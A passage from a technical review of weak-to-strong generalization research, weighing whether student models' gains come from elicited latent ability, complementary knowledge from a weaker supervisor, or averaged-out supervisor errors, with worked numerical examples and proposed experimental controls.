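| Supervisor only | 42.2% | 59.0% | Complementary knowledge |
| Neither | 12.2% | 8.8% | Mostly chance |

The student is right on 12.2% of the questions in the last row, where both of the other models are wrong. Some of these correct answers will be luck. The team found that fine-tuning a model on a different random half of the training questions changes about 11% of its answers, and on a two-choice question, changing a wrong answer makes it right. They take the 42.2% to be well above this background rate and conclude that the supervisor's knowledge adds to the gain, while elicitation remains important. How much it adds depends on how many questions fall into each group and on whether 12% is the right background rate.

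On questions that only the supervisor gets right, the student's accuracy ranges from 34.9% to 50.2% across pairs. Averaged over supervisors, it is 47% for the Gemma student, 41% for Llama and 38% for Qwen. The order reverses on questions that only the ceiling model gets right, where Qwen scores 74%, Llama 72% and Gemma 70%. Each question has only two possible answers, so when the supervisor and the ceiling model disagree, the student must agree with one of them. The Gemma student may therefore have followed its supervisors more closely, whether they were right or wrong.

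The same applies to Phi-2, the only supervisor from a developer with no student in the experiment. All three students did best on the supervisor-only questions when Phi-2 had trained them, as one would expect if a supervisor with a more distinctive background has more to teach. But they also did worst on the ceiling-only questions with Phi-2, because they agreed with it more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

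The difference between the table's two columns suggests how the student learns. On the training questions, where it had seen the supervisor's labels, it was right about as often on the supervisor-only questions as on the ceiling-only ones. On new questions it moved much closer to the ceiling model. Goel and colleagues describe this as the student falling back on its initial priors. Presumably only part of what it learned from the supervisor was general enough to apply beyond the training questions. The researchers see room for better training methods, because the student uses the supervisor's knowledge less than its own.

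Their higher ceiling of 89.2% is meant to show how much room there is for improvement. They count a question as answered correctly if either the supervisor or the ceiling model gets it right, so this figure exceeds the ordinary ceiling by the 2.9% of questions that only the supervisor gets right. No model scored 89.2%. To reach it, a student would have to agree with the correct model whenever only one of the two was right.

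Those 2.9 points also probably don't all reflect knowledge that the large model lacks. By the team's own figure, two copies of the ceiling model fine-tuned on different halves of the data should disagree on about 11% of questions. If the copies are equally accurate, each is right on about half of those. Counting a question as answered when either copy is right would then add about five points to one copy's accuracy, even though both copies have the same pre-training.

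### A model in which training joins the two kinds of knowledge

The experiment can indicate that the student learns from its supervisor, but not how the new knowledge and the old end up in one network. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work through a simple case in which this happens. Their example is holding a coherent conversation in an unfamiliar language. This takes vocabulary and grammar, which are fairly easy to learn but of little use for anything else, and logical reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful for many tasks. A small model can learn the grammar from examples, while a large one has already learned to reason.

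In the mathematical version, as in Awano and Suzuki's theory, each skill is a direction in the space of inputs, and learning it means turning some of the network's first-layer weights toward that direction. The correct output for an input x is

y = e(θ₁·x) + h(θ₂·x)

where θ₁ is the direction of the easy, specialised skill and θ₂ is the direction of the hard, general one. The two directions are at right angles.

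The shapes of the functions e and h determine whether a direction is easy or hard. Suppose that e(z) = z, which rises steadily along θ₁, and that h(z) = z² − 1, which takes the same value at z and −z. A small training step finds directions in which inputs and outputs rise together by multiplying each input's position along a direction by its output and averaging the products. For the easy skill, the positions 2 and −2 have outputs 2 and −2, so both products are 4 and they add up. For the hard skill, both positions have the output 3, so the products are 6 and −6, which cancel. The average along θ₂ is therefore zero, and a single step of this kind can't find that direction. The exact condition is that e has some straight-line trend and h has none. The number p in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes the same kind of difficulty.

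Training then goes as follows.

1. The supervisor starts with random first-layer weights and takes one gradient step on correct labels. Its weights turn partly toward θ₁ and, in the limit of a very large network, not at all toward θ₂.
2. The supervisor labels a fresh set of inputs. Because of what it has learned, its labels have a trend along θ₁.
3. The student starts with weights that already point partly along θ₂, which stands for its pre-training on other tasks that needed the hard skill. It knows nothing about θ₁.
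4. The student takes one gradient step on the supervisor's labels.

Moniri and Hassani prove that after this step the student's weights are aligned with both directions. They align with θ₁ because the supervisor's imperfect labels still rise along that direction, and the same averaging picks up the trend. They stay aligned with θ₂ because one step of limited size is not enough to remove that alignment. The proof assumes that the number of examples, the number of input dimensions and the width of both networks grow in proportion to one another.

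The supervisor's labels don't help the student retain the hard skill, so training needs to stop early. Moniri and Hassani warn that a student trained too long on these labels can forget θ₂. They relate this to earlier findings, including those of Burns and colleagues, that early stopping helps weak-to-strong training.

The theorem shows that the student's first-layer weights line up with both directions, but not that the student makes smaller errors than its supervisor. The second layer, which combines the first layer's outputs into an answer, stays fixed, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student uses both skills well. Moniri and Hassani ran simulations for the linear models elsewhere in their paper, but not for this one. The result is best read as showing that one network can gain a skill from its supervisor without immediately losing another it already had.

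The model departs from the elicitation view because the student starts with no information about θ₁ and learns something new from the supervisor's labels. In Awano and Suzuki's theory, pre-training had already narrowed the search to a small subspace, whereas here it gives the student no help with the easy skill.

But the supervisor in Moniri and Hassani's model teaches something different from what Goel and colleagues tried to isolate with their four groups of questions. It learned θ₁ from correct labels, and a ceiling model trained on correct labels would learn θ₁ by the same averaging while keeping θ₂. The ceiling model would then have learned everything the supervisor did, so the supervisor-only group would be empty apart from luck. Moniri and Hassani's model therefore supports complementary knowledge in the sense that CAPA measures, which compares the supervisor with the student before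 training. To explain why the supervisor gets some questions right that the ceiling model gets wrong, the supervisor would need a skill that the large model does not learn even from correct labels.

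## Gains that come from what the student cannot copy

A student can also become more accurate than its supervisor because it cannot reproduce some of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a task has two questions with numerical answers, and the student can only give the same number to both. The right answer to each is 3, and the supervisor answers 6 and 2. The student's closest match to the supervisor is 4 and 4, which is closer overall to the right answers than the supervisor's 6 and 2.

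The supervisor's average squared error is (9 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5, and the student's is (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1. The misfit, or average squared difference remaining between the two, is (4 + 4) ÷ 2 = 4. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the misfit, and *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that something similar holds for a large class of students.

### Why the gain is at least the misfit

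Charikar and colleagues prove that, with all three quantities measured as average squared differences,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The theorem requires three conditions. First, the functions the student could learn must form a convex set, meaning that averaging any two of them gives another function in the set. This holds when training changes only a network's last layer, which computes a weighted sum. Second, the set must contain the true function. Third, the student must find the function in the set closest to the supervisor's answers over all possible inputs. The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor.

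The proof treats each function as a point. In the example above, the supervisor is (6, 2), the truth is (3, 3), and the student can only be a point on the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal. Training moves the student to the point on that line closest to the supervisor, which is (4, 4).

One line runs from the student to the supervisor and another from the student to the truth. Because the set is convex, the second line lies inside it. If the angle between the two lines were less than 90 degrees, a small step toward the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor. But the student is already at the point in the set closest to the supervisor, so the angle must be at least 90 degrees. If it is exactly 90 degrees, the squared distance from supervisor to truth equals the sum of the other two squared distances, here 5 = 4 + 1. If the angle is wider, that squared distance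 exceeds the sum, and the gain is larger than the misfit.

A large misfit does not mean the student is good. A supervisor that answers 10 and −2 has an error of 37 and a misfit of 36, and its student still ends up at 4 and 4. A supervisor that answers 5 and 5 has a misfit of zero and produces no gain, because the student can copy it perfectly.

Charikar and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the supervisor with the smallest difference between its error and the misfit. They tested this on chemistry datasets, where models predict physical properties of molecules, using a 12-layer network as the student and each of eight much smaller networks as its supervisor. For lipophilicity, the rule picked the supervisor whose student had the lowest error (1.07, against 1.12 to 1.24 for the others). It also picked the best supervisor on a second dataset. On a third, it picked one whose student had an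 error of 5.0, when the best student's error was 3.8. For some supervisors the difference was negative. An error cannot be negative, so the theorem's conditions did not hold exactly. The rule also requires the supervisor's true error, so it needs some correct labels.

As predicted, the gain was almost equal to the misfit in simulations with 100 invented tasks. Results were similar on molecule data and in tests on scoring school essays and French reviews of public services. The pattern also held with a nonlinear step added to the student's last layer, which meant that its functions no longer formed a convex set.

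In another simulation the team swapped the roles and had an 8-layer network supervise a 2-layer one. The misfit then matched the amount by which the student was *worse* than its supervisor. The same happened with the original roles when the team cut the pre-training data to an eighth per task and halved the number of tasks, because the smaller network had then learned the better representation. Misfit alone therefore measures the size of the change in accuracy but not its direction, and predicting the direction requires knowing beforehand which model represents the task better.

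### What the theorem assumes about the student

Whether the misfit is a gain or a loss depends on whether the student can represent the truth. Suppose that in the two-question example the right answers are 6 and 2, so the supervisor is perfect. The student still lands on 4 and 4. Its error and the misfit are both 4, so the whole misfit is now a loss. The supervisor's two answers were right to differ, but the student could not express the difference, so training removed it just as it removed an error before.

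The condition is a form of latent ability. If only the last layer changes in training, some weighted sum of the student's existing activations must already give the right answer, and the labels help find that sum. Charikar and colleagues make this connection in a footnote, where they describe supervisors with a large misfit as the ones that best elicit what the strong model knows. They also prove a version for students that can only approximate the truth. It adds an error term proportional to the square root of the distance ε between the truth and the student's best function, and further terms that shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving those terms takes sixteen times as many labels.

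The theorem covers squared error, but most weak-to-strong experiments use classification. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. The paper measures misfit with KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another that depends on the order of comparison. Standard training averages the differences using the supervisor's probabilities as weights, but the proof requires using the student's.

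The convexity requirement is also a problem, since the average of two simple classifiers is usually not a simple classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju avoid this by training k classifiers on top of the student and using their weighted average as the student's answer. The guarantee then holds up to an error proportional to 1/√k.

The experiments used k = 100, with the smallest GPT-2 model as supervisor and the three larger ones as students. On all four language datasets, larger students had a larger misfit and a lower test loss. On three of the four, accuracy did not fall with size, although the theorem guarantees nothing about accuracy. But the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, which the theorem rules out when its conditions hold. The paper attributes this to the students being unable to represent the truth fully, since the strong models had a noticeable loss even when trained on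 correct labels.

To check, they scored both models against the best strong model's predictions instead of the correct answers, and gain and misfit then matched much more closely. This supports their diagnosis, but scoring this way also counts the supervisor as wrong on any question that it gets right and the best strong model gets wrong. Goel and colleagues looked for complementary knowledge on those questions. The misfit theorem can't account for such knowledge, because it holds exactly only where there is none.

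It is less clear how far the theorem explains the original OpenAI results. It fits the image experiment best, because training there changed only a linear probe. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained the whole network. A large network can fit almost any set of labels if trained long enough, so it could probably copy most of the supervisor's mistakes. Something else, such as limited training time, would have to prevent this.

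### When the supervisor's errors average out

In the two-question example, the student can't represent the difference between the answers, so it doesn't learn that part of the supervisor's error. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a less extreme case, in which both models can do the task almost perfectly but rely on different features. The supervisor makes mistakes only because its training labels contained random noise.

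Their example is recognising a car's brand from a photograph. The student looks at the logo, and the supervisor looks at the design of the whole car. Suppose a few wrong labels led the supervisor to give too much weight to round headlights, so that it mislabels some cars depending on their headlights. These mistakes seem random to a student that looks only at logos, because cars with the same logo come with many kinds of headlights. The mistakes therefore cancel out over enough photographs. If the student also relied on headlights, it would learn the supervisor's mistake.

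The theory needs three numbers to describe the features. The supervisor's intrinsic dimension, D, is roughly how many independent features it uses for the task, and the student's, S, is the same for the student. The overlap, V, is 0 if the two sets of features have nothing in common and equals the smaller of D and S if one set contains the other. If the supervisor learned from n noisy labels and then labelled N examples for the student, the errors due to noise are

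supervisor's error = σ² × D ÷ (n − D − 1)

student's error = σ² × [V + (S ÷ N) × (D − V)] ÷ (n − D − 1)

where σ² is the amount of noise in the supervisor's training labels. The student inherits the supervisor's error in full on the overlapping features. On the supervisor's other features it inherits only a share S ÷ N, which goes to zero as the number of pseudolabels grows.

Dong and colleagues used D = 200 and S = 100 in their simulations. The formulas give these values for the student's error as a share of the supervisor's.

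| Overlap | 1,000 pseudolabels | 10,000 pseudolabels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| 90 | 50.5% | 45.6% |

More pseudolabels help a lot when the overlap is small but make little difference when it is large, because adding labels can't remove most of the remaining error.

The simulations agreed with these formulas but also showed two limits. With an overlap of 90, the student beat its supervisor but did worse than the same strong model trained directly on the supervisor's n noisy labels, so using a supervisor had no benefit. When the noise was too low to dominate the models' other errors, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

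The team then had models estimate people's ages from about 24,000 real photographs of faces. The student was CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and text, and the supervisors were five image classifiers of increasing size. The student tended to recover more of the gap when the overlap was a smaller fraction of the supervisor's features. Its advantage grew when the team added random noise to the age labels, as expected if the gain comes from averaging out noise.

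In this account the supervisor has no knowledge that a ceiling model would lack. It contributes information about the task, which it got from labels, and the difference between the two models helps only because it makes the supervisor's mistakes harder for the student to learn. Dong and colleagues note that their result agrees with the correlation Goel and colleagues found between dissimilar mistakes and large gains. The correlation could therefore also arise without complementary knowledge. However, Goel and colleagues compared the models' answers, while Dong and colleagues compared their features.

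The weakest point of the analysis is its assumption that the errors come from random noise. If all the supervisor's training labels contained the same mistake, for instance because the people who wrote them shared a misconception, both models would learn it as part of the task, and averaging would not remove it. The analysis also treats both models as linear. Dong and colleagues defend this by arguing that fine-tuning changes a large model's weights so little that the model behaves approximately like a linear one. They leave open how much the student gains when the supervisor's features can't represent the task well.

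### A larger network with no pre-training

In both of these accounts, the student still has good features, which a real model would get from pre-training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) removes that advantage too. Its models are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and never changes. Each first-layer neuron responds to the input in its own arbitrary way, and training sets only the weights the second layer uses to add up the responses. The supervisor has few neurons and learns from correct labels, with as much data as it needs. The student has no pre-training and is trained only on the supervisor's labels. It has many more neurons than the supervisor, but they are no better individually.

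If such a student trains for long enough on unlimited data, it reproduces the supervisor exactly, errors included, so the gain comes from stopping early. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) gives a formula for how much of each component of the supervisor's function the student has learned after training for a time t. The share is 1 − e^(−ψt), where ψ is large for smooth, simple components and small for finely detailed ones, so the student learns the simple components first.

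The supervisor's errors are mostly in the fine detail of its function. It approximates a smooth function with a small number of neurons, too few for the fine detail of the individual neurons to cancel out. If training stops at the right time, the student learns the smooth part and little of the leftover detail.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the truth is a single simple component of size 1 and the supervisor's error is 0.1. The supervisor is the best possible fit for its number of neurons, so it must contain 0.9 of the truth plus leftover detail of size 0.3 (the error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.1). Let ψ be 1 for the simple component and 0.01 for the detail.

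| Training time | Amount of the truth learned | Amount of the supervisor's leftover detail learned | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.003 | 0.186 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.099 |

At time 5 the student's error is about a ninth of the supervisor's. By time 500 the student has copied nearly everything, and the advantage is gone.

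Medvedev and colleagues prove that with ReLU neurons, a common type, the student's error can be as low as roughly the supervisor's error to the power 1.49, and that a simpler linear version can reach the power 2. If the supervisor's error is 0.01, the student's error can therefore be as low as about 0.001 with ReLU neurons and 0.0001 in the linear version. Oliveira and Paquette obtain the power 2 for ReLU neurons as well, but their proof assumes, without proving it, that the random networks behave like a simpler Gaussian approximation. Their simulations match the approximation closely.

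Such a gain can also arise without early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* derives one from a limit on resources in the same kind of network. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression*, both models train with a penalty on large weights, and the gain is big enough to change the rate at which the test error falls.

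### How large these gains can be

Medvedev and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, the student's error is never less than three quarters of the square of the supervisor's error, no matter when training stops. The example above shows why such a limit exists. The student starts from zero and moves toward the supervisor's labels, which contain only 0.9 of the truth, so nothing pushes it past 0.9. The missing 0.1 contributes an error of 0.01, even if the student learns none of the leftover detail.

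This limit hardly matters when the supervisor is good. If the ceiling model's error is zero, the student can recover up to 92.5% of the gap when the supervisor's error is 0.1, and up to 62.5% when it is 0.5. A weaker form of the limit applies when each student in a chain labels data for the next, so repeating the process doesn't remove it.

The limit can fail if the student's second layer starts from pre-trained weights instead of zero, because those weights may already encode the part of the truth missing from the labels. This is another case of latent ability.

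Oliveira and Paquette describe a stricter limit, which applies when the supervisor is too small to represent part of the task. For example, the inputs might have 100 dimensions and the supervisor a million neurons. The truth is mostly a simple pattern, but about 1% of it is a complex pattern that the supervisor cannot represent. The supervisor's error is then on the order of 1%, nearly all of it from the complex pattern. The student can remove the supervisor's errors on the simple pattern, but its own error also stays on the order of 1% no matter when training stops, because the labels contain almost nothing of the complex pattern.

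The best time to stop training also depends on the target. A more complex target needs longer training, and a target with several parts may need a different time for each. In one of their examples, the supervisor can learn both parts, and either part alone would allow the power 2, but the best single stopping time for both gives only 5/3. Someone training a student on a task that nobody can check would have to choose the stopping time without knowing how complex the target is.

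Such a student can therefore remove errors the supervisor added but can't supply abilities the supervisor lacked. The random-feature networks show that a gain in accuracy alone is not evidence of elicitation.

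## How much of the gain each explanation accounts for

Researchers disagree about the cause of weak-to-strong gains partly because Burns and colleagues measure the gains relative to the supervisor, while Goel and colleagues measure them relative to the initial student. On average, Goel and colleagues' students gained 7.4 points but finished only 3.3 points ahead of their supervisors.

### Gain over the supervisor and gain over the initial student

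A student can outperform its supervisor only on questions the supervisor gets wrong. Its lead in accuracy is therefore the share of questions that only the student gets right, minus the share that only the supervisor gets right.

Complementary knowledge can't directly correct the supervisor's errors, because it concerns only questions that the supervisor gets right. It can keep the losses small and help the student catch up. The 3.3 points by which the student passes the supervisor need another source, such as latent ability, the filtering of errors, or lessons that the student draws from the supervisor's right answers and applies to questions the supervisor got wrong. This resolves much of the dispute, because the elicitation view mainly tries to explain how the student overtakes the supervisor, while the complementary-knowledge view can mainly explain how it catches up.

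The amount of complementary knowledge also depends on which version of the student one compares with the supervisor. The supervisor is 4.1 points more accurate than the initial student, so on at least 4.1% of all questions the supervisor must be right and the initial student wrong. If their error consistency is 0.5, the figure is about 11%. Against the ceiling model it is only 2.9%. Correct labels would therefore also have given the initial student most of what the supervisor could teach it.

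Other baselines are possible. Li and Cai point out that a student trained on a blend of several supervisors can beat the blend without beating the best single supervisor, and that beating either one doesn't imply that it matches a student trained on correct labels. Dong and colleagues use another baseline, the strong model itself trained on the same labels as the supervisor.

Goel and colleagues' ceiling model provides this comparison, because it learned from the same correct labels as the supervisor. It got 13.7% of questions wrong, while the student got 17.5% wrong. Weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks where nobody has correct labels to give the strong model, so this result doesn't count against it. But the same run can look like a success or a failure depending on the baseline.

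### Counting the questions in each group

How much each of Goel and colleagues' four groups of questions matters depends on its size, which can be calculated from the average accuracies. The supervisor gets 79.2% of questions right, the ceiling model gets 86.3% right, and at least one of the two is right on 89.2%. Adding the first two figures double-counts the shared questions, which both models get right, so these make up 79.2 + 86.3 − 89.2 = 76.3% of the total. The other sizes follow by subtraction.

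| Who is right | Share of questions | Student's accuracy | Student's right answers, in points | Effect on the student's lead over the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and ceiling model | 76.3% | 97.2% | 74.2 | −2.1 |
| Ceiling model only | 10.0% | 71.9% | 7.2 | +7.2 |
| Supervisor only | 2.9% | 42.2% | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Neither | 10.8% | 12.2% | 1.3 | +1.3 |
| Total | 100% | | 83.9 | +4.7 |

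The totals don't match the published figures of 82.5% for the student's accuracy and 3.3 points for its lead. This is probably because Goel and colleagues averaged each group's accuracy over the 15 tasks, so a task with a handful of questions in a group counts as much as one with hundreds. The rows are approximations that could be off by about a point, which matters because one of the disputed quantities is only about a point.

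The student gains about 8.5 points by correcting the supervisor's mistakes, 7.2 of them on questions that the ceiling model also gets right. It loses about 3.8 points on questions that the supervisor gets right, and more than half of that loss is on questions that the ceiling model gets right too. The student rarely misses the questions in this last group, but the group is so large that it still accounts for most of the loss.

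Each explanation's share is much less clear when the gain is measured from the initial student. The supervisor-only questions contribute at most 1.2 of the 7.4 points, or about a sixth, and only if the initial student got all of them wrong. The 7.2 points in the ceiling-only group are also an upper limit, since the initial student will have had some of those answers already. The ratio of 7.2 to 1.2 therefore doesn't mean the odds are six to one in favour of elicitation.

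An invented example shows how far off that reading could be. Suppose the initial student was right on 88% of the shared questions, 45% of the questions on which the supervisor and ceiling model disagree, and 20% of those that both get wrong. Its overall accuracy would be 75.1%, as in the experiment. The student would then have gained about 7 points on the shared questions, 2.7 on the ceiling-only questions and nothing on the supervisor-only questions.

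In this example, most of the gain falls in the group of questions that can't be credited to either explanation. Goel and colleagues list three sources the trained student can draw on: what the large model learned in pre-training, what the small model learned in pre-training, and the correct labels that the supervisor passes on indirectly. A right answer to a shared question could come from any of them. The initial student's accuracy in each group would at least show how many points of the gain fall in the shared group, and calculating it requires no further model runs once that student has answered the test.

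### What a right answer proves

Goel and colleagues make two claims that are too strong when they write that the student's accuracy on the ceiling-only questions "can only be due to successful elicitation" and that its accuracy on the supervisor-only questions can only come from complementary knowledge.

Every question in the experiment has two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50% in every group. The student scored only 42.2% on the supervisor-only questions. The figure is still informative, because the student isn't guessing at random, and whatever led the ceiling model to the wrong answer probably pushes the student toward it too. But the student would get some of these questions right without any help from the supervisor, and the argument depends on how many.

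Goel and colleagues compare the 42.2% with the student's 12.2% on the questions that both models get wrong. The comparison isn't fair, because the second kind of question is harder for the student to get right. With two options, both models must have chosen the same wrong answer, so the student has to differ from both to be right, whereas on a supervisor-only question it only has to match the supervisor. Any student whose answers fall between the two models' will do better on the supervisor-only questions, whatever the reason.

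The 11% of answers that change when a model learns from a different half of the data can't be compared directly with the 12.2%, because the 11% is a share of all answers and the 12.2% is a share of the questions that two models got wrong. If two equally accurate copies of the ceiling model differ on 11% of questions, each is right where the other is wrong on 5.5% of all questions. Each copy gets 13.7% of questions wrong, so the other answers about 40% of those correctly, with no supervisor involved.

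Research on image classifiers suggests that this is normal. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same pictures, changing only random details such as the order of the data. The two networks disagreed on about as many test pictures as each got wrong. If there were only two possible answers, each network would be right on about half of the pictures the other got wrong.

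Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate equals the error rate when a large set of such networks is well calibrated, meaning that the share of networks voting for an answer matches the chance that the answer is right. For example, on questions where 70% of the networks in a calibrated set vote yes, yes is the right answer 70% of the time. A random network is then wrong 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, and two random networks disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time.

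Single questions can be borderline in the same way. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 60,000 networks trained separately on a standard set of small photographs. About 36% of them classified one test image correctly, and about 61% classified another correctly. A researcher who trained only one network and saw it fail on the second image might wrongly conclude that such networks can't recognise it. Some of the supervisor-only questions are presumably borderline too.

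How much credit the supervisor gets for this group therefore depends heavily on the baseline.

| Accuracy expected without the supervisor's knowledge | Points credited to the supervisor | Share of the 7.4-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (every right answer counts) | 1.2 | 17% |
| 12% (student's accuracy where both models are wrong) | 0.9 | 12% |
| 40% (a retrained ceiling model, mistakes corrected evenly) | 0.1 | 1% |
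| 50% (guessing) | Less than zero | None |

The 40% is also a rough figure. Goel and colleagues seem to give their 11% for supervisors and large models together, and if the large models alone changed 8% of their answers, the baseline would be 29%. The student also does not behave like a retrained ceiling model. It is right on about a fifth of all the questions that the ceiling model gets wrong, half the share expected of a retrained copy. One possible reason is that the supervisor and the ceiling model learned from the same half of the data, and the student picked up some of that half's peculiarities through the supervisor. A retrained copy's corrections would probably also fall more often on questions that a small model can answer, which would push the baseline for the supervisor-only group above 40%. Given the published figures, the supervisor-only group could reflect real transfer or almost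 none.

A ceiling model can also understate what the large model knows. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on at most about 5,000 questions and, to save computing, trained only a small set of added weights. With better training, the large model might answer some of the questions that this ceiling model gets wrong. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows how much the method can matter. On three benchmarks, a carefully tuned prompt often did no better than guessing. Fine-tuning with no outside labels matched training on correct labels on two of them, which cover common misconceptions and school maths. On the third, which concerns which chatbot replies people prefer, it did substantially better than training on labels from human annotators, so a ceiling estimated from those labels would have been too low.

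### Corrections without latent ability

The ceiling-only questions have the opposite problem, because a student can correct its supervisor without having known the answer. Suppose a supervisor labels ten questions about photosynthesis and gets nine right. The student might learn the topic from those nine labels and then correctly answer a new photosynthesis question that the supervisor gets wrong. The ceiling model, which learned from correct labels, would probably get that question right too. The student's answer would then count as elicitation, even though the knowledge came from the supervisor's correct labels and ultimately from whoever wrote the supervisor's own training labels.

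Theory suggests that this can happen. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a two-layer network trained on a linear model's labels corrects some of them early in training when data are plentiful, but gets worse if training goes on too long. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes that this student has no advantage from pre-training. A large language model does have that advantage, and the prompting results make it unlikely that it learns most of its science from a few thousand yes-or-no labels. Even so, the 7.2 points are better read as an upper limit on elicitation's contribution in this group than as a measurement of it.

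On training questions where the supervisor and the ceiling model disagreed, seeing the supervisor's label moved the student toward the supervisor's answer by about 16 points when the label was wrong and 17 when it was right. This is what we would expect if the student partly memorised labels without telling the right ones from the wrong ones.

### Reading the correlation between similarity and gain

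Goel and colleagues' other evidence is the correlation of −0.85 between similarity before training and the gain over the initial student, which shrinks to −0.35 once they control for the accuracy gap. Much of this drop follows from how the measure works. They found that plain error consistency shows nearly the same trend as CAPA in this two-answer setting, and error consistency is easier to work with. A little algebra gives

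share of questions only the supervisor gets right = ½ × [(1 − error consistency) × (1 − chance agreement) + accuracy gap]

share of questions only the initial student gets right = ½ × [(1 − error consistency) × (1 − chance agreement) − accuracy gap]

where the accuracy gap is the supervisor's accuracy minus the initial student's. Subtract one from the other and the similarity term disappears, leaving only the gap. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly therefore gains exactly the accuracy gap, however similar or different the two models are. Similarity can affect the gain only if the student does something other than copy, for instance by taking more of the supervisor's right answers than its wrong ones.

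The accuracy gap between two models also limits how similar they can look. A supervisor with 90% accuracy and an initial student with 50% must differ on at least 40% of questions, and they would agree on 50% by chance, so their error consistency can't be higher than (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. For models at 79.2% and 75.1%, the limit is about 0.88. Tasks on which the supervisor is far ahead will therefore combine low similarity with a large gain, even if similarity has no effect on the gain.

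Controlling for the gap removes that effect, but not the effect of how much room the initial student has to improve. With a supervisor four points ahead, an initial student at 60% has far more room than one at 94%. Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Similarity may therefore partly reflect how much room is left, which may explain part of the −0.35.

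The variance account can explain the remaining correlation even if the supervisor has no special knowledge. If two supervisors are equally accurate, the one whose mistakes look more random to the student will have the lower similarity and lead to the larger gain.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds a related effect in data where an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right answer, such as a grassy background in pictures of cows. If exceptions are equally common in the supervisor's data and the student's, the student relies less on the misleading feature than its supervisor does. This advantage adds to the gain from averaging out random errors and, like that gain, grows as the two models become less similar. At least two theories therefore predict a negative correlation between similarity and gain without complementary knowledge, so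 the correlation isn't evidence for that explanation in particular.

### Controls that would separate the readings

Several of the missing comparisons would take little extra work. Goel and colleagues had already fine-tuned models on the other half of the data to see how many answers change, so they could score those retrained ceiling models in each of the four groups. If a retrained model is right on about 42% of the supervisor-only questions, the supervisor's knowledge isn't needed to explain the result on that group. If it is right on only about 15%, the case for transfer becomes much stronger.

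Training ten ceiling models instead of one would allow a stricter definition, under which a question is beyond the large model only if nearly all ten get it wrong. The supervisor-only group would shrink from at most about 145 test questions per run, perhaps to a few dozen. If a student often got the remaining questions right, that would be hard to explain unless the supervisor had taught it something.

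Comparing supervisors needs no further training, because the experiment already trained each student under four of them. One can take the questions that Phi-2 gets right and the ceiling model gets wrong, and compare the student trained on Phi-2's labels with versions that differ only in which supervisor's labels they saw. If Phi-2's student does no better than the others on those questions, its right answers there didn't come from Phi-2.

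Estimating elicitation's share of the gain requires training the same students on the same tasks without a supervisor, which could be done with the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Its results suggest that the outcome depends on model size. The method matched training on correct labels with a 70-billion-parameter Llama but fell moderately short with an 8-billion-parameter one, which is about the size of Goel and colleagues' students. Any gain from such a run would come without weak labels, so subtracting it from the weak-to-strong gain would give a rough estimate of what the supervisor adds, including anything it adds just by showing what the task is.

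The most useful test of the correlation would compare different supervisors within a single task, because similarity varies mostly between tasks. Researchers could also test the variance account by changing how many correct labels the supervisor learns from, or by averaging the labels of several copies of the same supervisor. Averaging removes much of the random error and leaves the knowledge the copies share. If dissimilar pairs still gained more after that, averaged-out noise would be a poor explanation for their larger gains. In Dong and colleagues' simulations, the share of the gap recovered could fall as the supervisor's labelled examples increased, which gives the variance account a testable prediction.

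Later work seems to have cited the result more often than tested it. Li and Cai, for example, cite it as evidence that gains depend on complementarity beyond accuracy, but confirming that interpretation would require the missing controls.

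## Whether the gains need abilities learned in pre-training

Researchers can test whether weak-to-strong gains depend on what the student learned in pre-training by changing what it learned and keeping everything else the same. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Wei Yao and colleagues did this with copies of a model saved at successive points in pre-training. Other teams have hidden a known ability inside a model, or removed the supervisor and had the model label its own training data.

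### The same student at different stages of pre-training

Yao and colleagues used two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, whose developers published checkpoints saved throughout pre-training. They tested 154 checkpoints of Pythia and 317 of OLMo, with supervisors such as the 1-billion-parameter versions of the same models. The task was reward modelling, with one dataset comparing chatbot replies for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Each dataset supplied 4,000 comparisons with correct labels, 4,000 for the supervisor to label and 4,000 for testing. Every checkpoint learned from the supervisor's labels in a single pass.

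The earliest checkpoints did not beat the supervisor. Accuracy then rose above the supervisor's and levelled off, with some fluctuation. For Pythia, roughly the first 15 checkpoints did not beat the supervisor. Pythia's developers saved 11 checkpoints in the first 512 training steps and then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000, so the 15th comes from step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training.

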